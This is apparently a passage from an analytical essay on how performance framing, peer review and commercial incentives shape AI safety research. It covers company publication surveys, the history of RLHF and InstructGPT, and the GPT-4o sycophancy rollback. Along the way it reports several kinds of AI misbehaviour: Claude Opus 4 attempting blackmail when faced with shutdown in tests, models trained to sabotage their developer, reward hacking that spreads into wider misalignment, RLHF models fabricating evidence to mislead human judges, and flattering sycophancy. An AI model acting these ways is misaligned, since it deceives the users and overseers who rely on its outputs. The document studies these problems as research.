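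Even reviewers who ask only for fair comparisons can influence what researchers work on. In the AxBench tests, prompting steered models better than any of the interpretability methods. A researcher who expects reviewers to ask for a prompting baseline may choose a task on which prompting does badly, or abandon the project. That is less harmful than a demand for higher scores, since an honest researcher can still publish a narrower claim. But if reviewers applied Orgad and colleagues' checklist more strictly than intended, they would demand that every method beat prompting and fine-tuning. They would then reward performance more than Orgad and colleagues say they do now.

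### How researchers presented six papers

Six papers show how differently researchers present methods that bear on safety. They include well-known papers on steering, process supervision and a related kind of fine-tuning, and a critical study of steering. The papers illustrate performance framing, but we can't use them to measure how reviewers respond to it, because they are not a random sample and conferences accepted at least five of them. Their abstracts also show what the researchers chose to stress, whether or not a reviewer asked for it.

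*Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) begins with the problem of reliably controlling what language models do. Its method computes a steering direction from the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts. In *ActAdd Steering Language Models Without Optimization*, a post for alignment researchers, the team called this an "alignment method" and stressed that it needs almost no data and no further training. One co-author added in a summary that it takes far less computing and effort than fine-tuning or RLHF. The team therefore promoted the method for its efficiency and control, not for a higher score on a standard benchmark.

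For ICLR 2025, Turner and colleagues retitled and expanded the paper and worked mainly with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a much newer model than the GPT-2-XL of their early experiments. Reviewers often ask for tests on newer models because they want realistic evidence, not higher scores. But few people still used GPT-2-XL by then, so the team had good reasons to switch without being asked.

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) gave much more prominence to a benchmark result. According to the abstract, steering raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a small model, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, but there was a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness. NeurIPS accepted the paper as a spotlight, an honour for a small share of papers, so disclosing the trade-off did not prevent it from succeeding. The field treats TruthfulQA as a measure of safety, which raises the possibility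 that reviewers like any large improvement on a known benchmark, whether it measures safety or capability.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2024) presented process supervision to ICLR as a way to train more reliable models, since even the best ones still made logical mistakes. A reviewer could value that reliability as a safety benefit or as better mathematics, and the authors didn't have to choose one to emphasize.

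Representation fine-tuning is the clearest case of a performance gain drawing attention away from understanding. The method grew out of interpretability research and trains small changes to a model's activations instead of its weights. The paper's abstract stressed that the method used 15 to 65 times fewer trained parameters than LoRA and almost always beat the best comparable methods. NeurIPS also accepted this paper as a spotlight. In *What is representation finetuning?*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024) wrote that they hadn't expected to reach the state of the art. They hoped people would see the method as a way to learn how language models work, and not just as another technique to benchmark against.

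Two papers suggest that ACL values more than performance gains. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) won an Outstanding Paper Award and a further award for work on ethics, bias and fairness. A year later, ACL accepted *Steering off Course* (2025), which found that steering methods failed to help many models and sometimes made things worse. However, Karl and colleagues consider negative results about existing methods the easier kind to publish, and a team that found the same problems with a steering method it had invented might have had more trouble publishing them.

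Single decisions like these are weak evidence because reviewers are inconsistent. Rogers and Augenstein give the example of ELMo, an influential language model. Reviewers at ICLR gave the ELMo paper low scores, but it later won an award at another conference.

### How to find out

Researchers could study this question using ICLR's public records for 2017 to 2025, which cover more than 28,000 submissions, including rejected ones. Before looking at the decisions, they could pick out every submission that proposes a safety method and record whether it claims a safety gain, a performance gain or a new technique. They could then separate reviewers' requests for a fair comparison from requests that the method score higher, and compare the first draft with the final one to see what was added. If reviewers reward performance, papers with a performance gain should do better than papers with similar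 safety results and no such gain.

ICLR 2026 would need separate treatment. After a security breach, the conference reset every review score to its value before the authors replied, stopped the discussion and assigned new area chairs. The final scores therefore can't show whether new experiments changed reviewers' minds.

Such a study would still leave room for doubt, because the teams that get the best scores may also write the best papers. An experiment could deal with this. Karl and colleagues suggest reviewing papers in two stages, so that reviewers first judge the idea and the planned experiments without seeing any results. A conference could adapt this by showing the safety results to all reviewers of a paper, but the performance results to only a random half. Any consistent difference between the two groups' ratings would come from the performance results, since the rest of the paper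 would be the same.

The experiment would not need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ in the average score, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

reviews, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If σ is 1.5 points and the difference is half a point, n is about 141. It would be best to use only one review per group from each paper, because reviews of the same paper tend to resemble each other. That would take about 141 papers with performance gains, and a similar number with losses to see whether reviewers punish them. ICLR receives thousands of papers a year, though the number that propose safety methods is much smaller.

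The conference should also hide the safety results, instead of the performance results, from some reviewers. If a strong safety result raised scores as much as a strong performance result, researchers could win reviewers over by measuring safety well and wouldn't need to present their methods as performance gains. If only the performance result raised scores, critics would have good reason to worry about what peer review encourages.

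Even this experiment would miss researchers who never submit. Karl and colleagues fear that researchers may drop a safety method when they find that it lowers accuracy. To detect this, a funder could ask safety researchers to register their projects at the start and then check which ones they finished. Researchers in some other sciences register studies in advance, but few machine-learning researchers do.

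## Does commercial usefulness decide which safety methods get developed?

AI companies can start or drop a research project without a reviewer's approval. So even if reviewers never rewarded performance, a company might still pay mainly for safety research that improves its products. Two surveys counted the papers companies publish, and both found that companies concentrate on a few topics, but paper counts can't show why.

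### What three companies published

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) reviewed research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They wanted to help governments and philanthropists avoid paying for work that companies would do anyway. They included technical research on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents, and left out work on systems already in use.

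They drew up 11 categories from earlier research agendas and conversations with experts. They then searched the companies' websites, and searched a preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author who worked at one of the companies. These searches produced 80 relevant papers. They put each paper in the single category that best fitted its title and abstract.

The last column of this table summarises what they expected each kind of research to do for the usefulness of a company's AI systems.

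| Area | Papers | Share | Expected effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Large for RLHF, little yet for newer methods |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | Indirect, possibly significant |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | 13% | Allows riskier uses, sometimes with lower peak performance |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | May give hints for improving capabilities |
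| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% | Could be negative |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Significant |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Unlikely in the near future |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% | None, except by allowing wider use |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | Little |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Valuable as AI agents spread |
| Control of untrusted AI | 0 | 0% | None, except by allowing wider use |

Model organisms are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the misbehavior, much as biologists study mice. Multi-agent safety is research on the risks that arise when AI systems interact. Safety by design is the search for alternatives to today's deep learning that would be safer from the start, such as AI with a mathematical proof that its risk is below some limit.

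### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives for a company to do each kind of research. A good reputation for safety can attract customers and staff. Regulation can reward research that helps a company comply, but can also discourage research that might lead to stricter rules. Safety research can also be commercially useful when it improves the product, and performance framing appeals to this third incentive.

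All three incentives favour RLHF, which makes chatbots much more helpful and less likely to offend people or produce things the law may prohibit, such as hate speech. But the human feedback category also includes debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges, and other methods that still needed years of work. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer methods that would benefit them sooner. The 39% therefore doesn't show how much effort went into scalable oversight.

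Companies have mixed incentives to work on interpretability. Few customers notice it, but impressive results help a company recruit. Several governments were considering rules requiring AI decisions to be explainable, which would favour a company that understood its models well, but progress in interpretability might encourage governments to introduce such rules sooner. Interpretability could also help engineers design better models, though nobody could say which capabilities would improve.

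Companies had much less reason to study power-seeking. The danger came mainly from future systems, so studying it would do little for a company's reputation. Regulators would struggle to ban power-seeking because much of it is legal and acceptable. Preventing it could also make a product worse. For example, an AI system that manages a supply chain has to make complex plans and pursue its goals persistently, the same tendencies that worry safety researchers.

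These three examples fit the idea that usefulness decides what companies study, but the rest of the table fits it less well. Delaney and colleagues expected honest AI to be significantly more useful, yet they found only three papers on it, the same number as for power-seeking. They found none on multi-agent safety, which they also considered valuable. They found 19 on interpretability, whose commercial benefit was uncertain.

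Secrecy could explain part of this. A company has the most reason to hide safety research that also improves its products, since competitors could copy it. Delaney and colleagues make this point about honest AI. If they are right, a count of published papers understates the effect of commercial usefulness, and nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

### What the count missed

The survey missed even some published work. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the survey, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind said the survey had missed about half of his company's interpretability output. He listed three papers, two blog posts similar in quality to some that the survey had counted for Anthropic, and two more papers that would count under a broader definition. Delaney replied that most of the papers had neither the right words in their titles nor a link from the company's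 website. He decided not to add them because correcting the figures for only one company would make the comparison inconsistent.

The omissions affect comparisons between companies more than comparisons between topics. Adding all seven items would raise interpretability from 24% to 30% of the total, still second to human feedback. But Delaney and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had produced 12 of the 17 interpretability papers, or 71% (their table lists 19). Adding the seven from Google DeepMind would make Anthropic's share 12 of 24, or 50%.

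The assessments of incentives are also judgements. Delaney and colleagues gave reasons for them but no scores, and they already knew which topics had many papers. Someone who knows that companies publish a lot on interpretability can easily think of a commercial reason why they do.

### Companies compared with universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared research from five companies, the three above plus Meta and Microsoft, with research from six American universities. It covered January 2020 to March 2025 and included research on AI products already in use. It used keywords and then a language model to select 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 on generative AI. The model also sorted the selected papers into eight categories.

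Many papers had authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half a paper. By this count, the companies had 1,527 papers on generative AI and the universities had 3,578. The companies' papers were cited more, about 120,000 times compared with 79,000, so the companies' choice of topics probably influences other researchers.

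The companies' safety research concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for terms related to high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of the companies' papers contained any of these terms. Strauss and colleagues argue that business incentives increasingly shape company research, and that companies have financial reasons to play down problems with products they already sell.

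But the universities' figure was only 6%, and universities don't sell chatbots, so commercial incentives at the companies can't directly explain most of the neglect. They might explain some of it indirectly, because university researchers rarely have access to records of how people use AI products. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction, also argues that industry has drawn academic research towards its own interests through money, computing and high salaries. But it describes its list of causes as "heavily based on our perception".

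Strauss and colleagues defined alignment to include work that makes AI systems "functional, helpful, and harmless", so research that only made a chatbot more helpful could count as safety.

The keyword counts are better evidence of commercial priorities. Each percentage in this table is a share of all the generative AI papers from that group.

| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
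| Hallucinations, coding errors and other inaccuracy | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Sycophancy, persuasion, addiction and reward hacking | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |

Companies devoted about twice as large a share of their papers to inaccuracy as universities did, and about a third as large a share to misinformation. We would expect this if commercial usefulness mattered, since customers want accurate answers, while misinformation mostly harms people other than the customer who produces it. But the company counts are small, and a keyword search can miss papers that use other words.

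### How the 2024 forecast turned out

Delaney and colleagues also expected companies' incentives to study model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to grow little in the next few years, and warned that progress might be slow unless others funded the work. But they noted that Anthropic, which had pioneered model organisms, might continue anyway, and that multi-agent safety would become more relevant as companies built more autonomous agents.

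The forecast was wrong about model organisms. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists at least seven pieces of work between March 2025 and March 2026 that used them. In one exercise, Anthropic had one team train a model to exploit errors in the reward models that score its answers. Four other teams, who didn't know this, received one of the 52 bad behaviours the model had learned and had to explain its cause and find other behaviours with the same cause. A year later, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models with behaviours they don't admit to when asked, such as opposition to AI regulation.

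Anthropic had found a practical use for such models. The company audits its models for dangerous behaviour before release, and it can test the audit on a model with a known fault. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the company's audit on three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. A person working with an AI auditor identified all three saboteurs and didn't flag the harmless models. The saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they were doing, so this was a fairly easy test.

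Delaney and colleagues also expected companies to avoid model organisms because alarming results could lead to regulation. A similar prospect seems to have attracted Anthropic. *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (Axios, 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 had attempted blackmail in tests when faced with shutdown. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers". These tests served the same purpose as model organisms, making a possible danger visible, although they didn't use models trained to misbehave.

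Other companies changed less. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists two pieces of OpenAI research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour misbehaves more widely. Judging by their titles, none of the 14 Google DeepMind outputs it lists is mainly about model organisms. The forecast therefore failed largely because of Anthropic, which Delaney and colleagues had named as a possible exception.

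They were partly right about multi-agent safety. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, argued that very general AI might first appear as a group of less capable agents working together. It proposed testing such agents in controlled markets with audits and reputation systems. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that teams of AI agents found solutions that were more effective but less aligned than those found by single agents.

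These are signs of growing interest in a field that is still small. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that older fields have methods for avoiding conflict and collusion between agents, but that researchers have yet to apply them to the most advanced AI systems. In *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), Google DeepMind, together with philanthropic and government funders, announced up to $10 million for outside researchers. Delaney and colleagues had said outside money might be necessary, though they hadn't predicted that an AI company would help organise it.

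The forecast for safety by design has mostly been correct. The closest exceptions are Anthropic's work on confining dangerous knowledge to parts of a model that developers can switch off, and OpenAI's work on sparse models that are easier to understand. Neither replaces deep learning or comes with a proof of safety.

Control research, which tries to keep AI safe even if it is working against its developers, is harder to explain by commercial usefulness. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on it and few incentives for it, but they expected companies to take it up if outsiders showed that it was promising. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post asked why they hadn't predicted continued neglect. By late 2025, Arb Research listed control among the work of safety teams at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Control doesn't make a model more capable, but it may let a company use a model that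 it doesn't fully trust. If that counts as commercial usefulness, so does the benefit of almost any successful safety method, and usefulness can't predict which methods get developed.

Some of the apparent growth since 2024 may also come from companies publishing more of what they already did. In *Announcing*, a post about OpenAI's new alignment blog, an OpenAI researcher wrote that the company had more safety research inside it than they had expected, but that this work "didn't really have a place to go". The blog's first post, *Hello World*, says the blog will share work that would otherwise have stayed unpublished. Informal posts are also easier to produce than the papers Delaney and colleagues mostly counted, so we can't compare the two periods just by counting publications.

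### Other reasons why companies study what they do

One alternative explanation is that researchers study a problem once models start to show it. Delaney and colleagues predicted this for power-seeking, which was hard to test on models too weak to do it. In 2025, Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks in its real training environments also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute then partly reproduced the result with other training environments in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built for long-running tasks, that failed in ways pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and used the failures to design new tests.

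The timing only partly supports this explanation. Anthropic published its research on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until they see a trigger, in January 2024, well before Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail. But it did much more of this work afterwards. Real failures also give a company a commercial reason to act, because few customers want an agent that might blackmail them. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic wrote new training data in which fictional AI characters explain why they choose not to behave this way, and says every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on its test for this behaviour. The company may have been responding to the danger, the threat to its sales or both.

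Another possibility is that researchers choose problems on which they can make progress. The best evidence comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit with nothing to sell. For years it was a leading supporter of agent foundations, which tries to define ideas such as agency mathematically and which Delaney and colleagues count as safety by design. It moved away from this work because it had become pessimistic about getting significant results in time. Companies may have avoided safety by design for the same reason.

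Measurable problems also get more attention because they are more tractable. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude trained other models to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy. The experiment used public benchmarks to judge whether each attempt worked. As AI does more of the research, problems with a good benchmark may get even more attention. This would closely resemble the effect of performance framing, but the scores would measure safety and the cause would be the need for quick feedback.

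The interests of founders and staff matter too. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI compete for many of the same customers, so if commercial usefulness alone decided what they studied, they should study similar things. Yet Anthropic published far more on interpretability than the other two in the survey. Including the papers Conmy listed narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Delaney and colleagues think the gap may reflect Anthropic's values and history, but they left such values out of their analysis because they couldn't tell how these would affect the choice of topics.

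Researchers can also take topics with them from one company to another. OpenAI disbanded the team that Jan Leike co-led, which was working on using AI to help with safety research, and Leike then announced that he would continue this work at Anthropic. Arb Research quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that he very rarely gets to have anybody work on anything, because researchers choose for themselves. He may have exaggerated, since he can still decide which teams exist and how much computing they get. But safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at each of the five large companies in Arb Research's table, so a few hires could noticeably change a company's safety research.

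Finally, companies may choose not to fund a topic because others already do. The British government committed £59 million to a programme on AI with guaranteed safety, which is one kind of safety by design. This gave companies less reason to pay for similar work, whether or not it would have been useful to them.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Comparing research at companies and other organisations over time would help answer this question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that work on model organisms rises from 1% to 10% of safety research at companies, and from 1% to 9% at universities and nonprofits. The arrival of new models, which both groups saw, could explain most of the rise, and only one percentage point would need an explanation specific to companies. If the share outside companies had stayed at 1%, company incentives or staff would be a much better explanation. The comparison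 would be fair only if researchers outside companies had similar access to models and computing.

Researchers who move to a company with different products offer another comparison. If they switch to topics that suit those products, the company's commercial needs probably influence their choice of topic more than their own interests do. The reverse is probably true if they keep studying the same topic.

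The most useful evidence would be the projects that companies turned down. A company could record every safety proposal, the performance gains its supporters predicted, how difficult it seemed and whether managers approved it. An outside researcher could then check whether proposals with a performance gain got more staff and computing than equally promising ones without it. The record would also need to include projects that teams stopped after early results. If most of these had reduced risk but failed to improve the product, teams would be selecting methods for their commercial usefulness. Teams would instead be using measurement to improve safety research if they usually stopped because a method failed to reduce risk, as Google DeepMind's researchers did when sparse autoencoders performed worse than simpler methods at detecting harmful requests.

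A manager may approve a useful method no matter how its inventors describe it, so approval alone doesn't show that performance framing works. To measure the effect of the description, a company could randomly assign each manager one of two versions of the same proposal. Both would contain the same results, but one would open with the safety benefit and the other with the performance gain. If managers approved both equally often, the framing would make little difference, though usefulness might still matter a great deal. If they approved the performance version more often, researchers would have an incentive to present safety work as a performance gain, and perhaps to choose projects they could present that way.

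## Human feedback: adopted because it made models useful

RLHF began as a safety project, and companies adopted it because people preferred the models it produced. Its inventors wanted AI systems to do what people want, even when nobody can write that down precisely. The training rewards behaviour that people rate highly, which is slightly different because people can't always tell a good answer from one that is only convincing.

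### Learning a goal from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. Programmers usually write the rule that gives out the reward, which is easy for a video game with a score but much harder for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out that when the rule only roughly captures the task, the system often earns the reward without doing what people wanted. They linked this to wider concerns that AI systems would pursue the wrong objectives.

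In *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI announced joint work with DeepMind's safety team and described it as a step towards safe AI. It argued that getting a complex goal slightly wrong could lead to dangerous behaviour, so it would be safer if people didn't have to write the goal at all.

The 2017 method already combined human comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning, but people compared one- to two-second clips of a system's behaviour instead of written answers. All three steps ran at the same time, so people kept judging the system's newest behaviour.

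The reward model scores every moment of a clip. If the scores add up to R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

With R₁ = 3 and R₂ = 2, P is about 73%. If the person picks the second clip anyway, training lowers R₁ relative to R₂. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random, since people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

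With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks without access to the real reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

Christiano and colleagues stressed cost as well as safety. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game would cost about $36 in wages, not much more than the $25 of computing needed for training. Many researchers had assumed that human feedback was too expensive for modern systems, so this low cost was probably the result most likely to get the method used.

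The experiments also revealed a weakness that later became important. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the system exploited gaps in what the reward model had learned. In the game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys. The researchers concluded that people must keep giving feedback as the system learns.

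The other weakness was that people could judge only what they saw. OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The team was able to fix this because someone had noticed the problem, and they added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI later applied RLHF to GPT-3, a language model it was already selling. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next piece of text on a web page, not to follow instructions. Someone who asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might get back a list of similar requests, according to *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (Kahn, 2022).

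In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) presented getting models to follow instructions as an alignment problem and said they wanted models to be helpful, honest and harmless. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the models' answers, mostly to prompts from OpenAI's customers. They called the resulting models InstructGPT.

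The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3's prompt included examples that helped it follow instructions.

Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers brought, spending more on alignment was then a better investment than training larger models. This framed alignment as a cost-effective way for companies to improve performance.

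The safety results were less impressive. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but not otherwise. It was no less biased than GPT-3, and it was much more toxic when explicitly asked for toxic text.

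That last result followed from the team's training choices. When a user asked for something harmful, the contractors who produced the training data put helpfulness first. In the final evaluation, the team asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because it "really" cared about these. The team called the models' willingness to follow harmful instructions perhaps their greatest limitation and left refusals for later work.

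RLHF also made GPT-3 worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), commonsense reasoning (HellaSwag) and translation from French to English. The team called this an alignment tax and reduced it by mixing some of the original pretraining into the new training. In simplified form, the model learned to maximise

reward − β × drift + γ × fit to pretraining text

Here drift measures how far the model has moved from an earlier version trained only to imitate good answers, and β and γ set the weights of the second and third terms. The third term keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text. Adding it reduced the drops in score on every test, and contractors liked the answers just as much. It also raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, though the model still lagged behind GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Increasing β instead worked less well, because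 it lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored the reading scores.

Ouyang and colleagues wanted a low alignment tax partly because companies might not adopt a technique with a high one. RLHF still made models worse on academic tests, but it made them better at the work customers were paying for. Jan Leike told Kahn that test customers and reviewers much preferred InstructGPT. OpenAI followed its customers' preference and made InstructGPT the default for all of them in January 2022.

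One safeguard from 2017 was already weaker in this version. Most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT's reward model were between answers from models trained only by imitation, and only some involved models already trained with RLHF. OpenAI relied partly on the penalty for drift to stop the model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The penalty was a reasonable substitute, but it only limits how far a model can exploit those mistakes and doesn't help identify them.

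### Did RLHF speed up AI?

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some safety researchers began to regret RLHF. In 2023, Christiano publicly defended his work on it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF had made ChatGPT a success and so had drawn a lot of money into AI.

Christiano said he had always seen RLHF as a first step. He was more interested in scalable oversight, such as having AI help human evaluators. All of these methods learn from expensive human evaluations, and before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to considered this impractical. RLHF showed that it could be done. He also rejected the idea that progress on RLHF was automatically progress on alignment.

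The two disagreed about what would have happened without this work. Habryka thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that without it OpenAI would have struggled to train a chatbot it could control well enough to sell. He pointed out that no other company focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system, except Anthropic, which he discounted because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

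Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had just trained it to imitate good conversations. In his view, it caused a sensation because language models were already much better than the public realised, and people would have found this out anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also thought the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT would have invented RLHF, or something equally good, on its own.

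The InstructGPT results give Habryka some support. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to one of the same size trained only by imitation about 73% of the time. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim by Christiano, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF. The better-known comparison with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 is much less relevant, because GPT-3 had not been trained to imitate good answers and had no RLHF. However, contractors' preferences between answers are weak evidence of how many people would have used a slightly worse chatbot, or how much investors would have paid for it.

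Habryka also cited the chatbot that Microsoft added to Bing in early 2023, which was apparently trained without RLHF and behaved so erratically that he considered it commercially unviable. Christiano replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. This one case can't show how much of the chatbot's behavior came from the lack of RLHF and how much came from poor training.

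Another participant suggested that RLHF might improve good answers only slightly but do much more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely on how well it avoids bad answers. If so, part of RLHF's commercial value came from a safety benefit, which would explain why companies kept that benefit. But the behaviour that embarrasses a company today may have little to do with whether a more capable system would pursue goals its developers never intended.

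Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they compared numbers. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion and attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF. Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. After Habryka explained that he put total investment in AI at $200–500 billion a year, Christiano said he would probably accept an increase of 2–5%.

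Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much the release of ChatGPT had sped up the arrival of very powerful AI. Christiano guessed one to four weeks. Habryka guessed closer to 8–16 weeks, because he thought the new money would go unusually directly into building such AI and feared a race between Google and Microsoft. If RLHF accounted for half of Habryka's estimate, it brought powerful AI forward by four to eight weeks. Christiano thought his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought it forward by perhaps a few days.

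These are guesses, and no experiment can rerun 2022 without RLHF. But they show that someone can accept most of the critics' account of how RLHF attracted investment and still think the method was worth developing. Whether it was depends on how much a few weeks matter and how much safety RLHF provides.

### When people approve of wrong answers

Researchers need tasks with known answers to find out whether RLHF makes models better or only more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks. In one, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and in the other it wrote computer programs.

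The researchers trained models with about 7 billion parameters and compared them before and after RLHF. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one based on careful judgements of similar answers and one based on general ratings of chatbots. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they rewarded the model for writing programs that passed two simple tests, which imitated how their evaluators checked code.

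They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer and the students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it had a large effect on the people:

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
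|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, careful judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the readers ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, so they hadn't become careless. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and tested them a little more.

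The models had learned several ways to mislead. When they were wrong about a passage, they made up more plausible evidence, including statistics, and their arguments were more consistent. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and tended to pass the tests the students wrote. In one example, a program passed all of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the much more thorough official ones. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its mistake was easy to find.

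Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. These models became more accurate and, when they were wrong, misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

The study is limited by its models, which were small even for 2024, and by its evaluators, who would have caught more mistakes with more time or better tools. The programming result is also less surprising than it looks, because a model rewarded for passing simple tests will get good at passing them. The results on questions are stronger evidence because those rewards came from human judgements. Collecting fresh comparisons, the remedy from 2017, would not have helped much if the same hurried people had supplied them.

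These results also weaken the performance claims made for RLHF. OpenAI's main evidence that InstructGPT was better was that contractors preferred its answers, and a model can win that comparison by being more persuasive. The finding that InstructGPT made things up half as often is more reliable because the contractors, who judged that too, could check each answer against the text in the prompt.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o

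In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several rewards, which reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like them. The update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI thought this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward that limited sycophancy. It also said that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and because several changes came at once, it doesn't show how much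 of the problem the ratings caused.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could confirm their impression. OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

In this case, users seemed to prefer the version that had lost a safety property, so the measure of usefulness may have rewarded the loss rather than just failing to detect it. In the toy model of adoption, by contrast, the version without the safety property at best matched the full version's performance.

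*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's earlier admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records only a user's first reaction to an answer, and the user may later regret following it.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if users liked the model and the only evidence was expert judgement. If OpenAI keeps that promise, safety will have some weight regardless of what users prefer.

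### Models that game their grading

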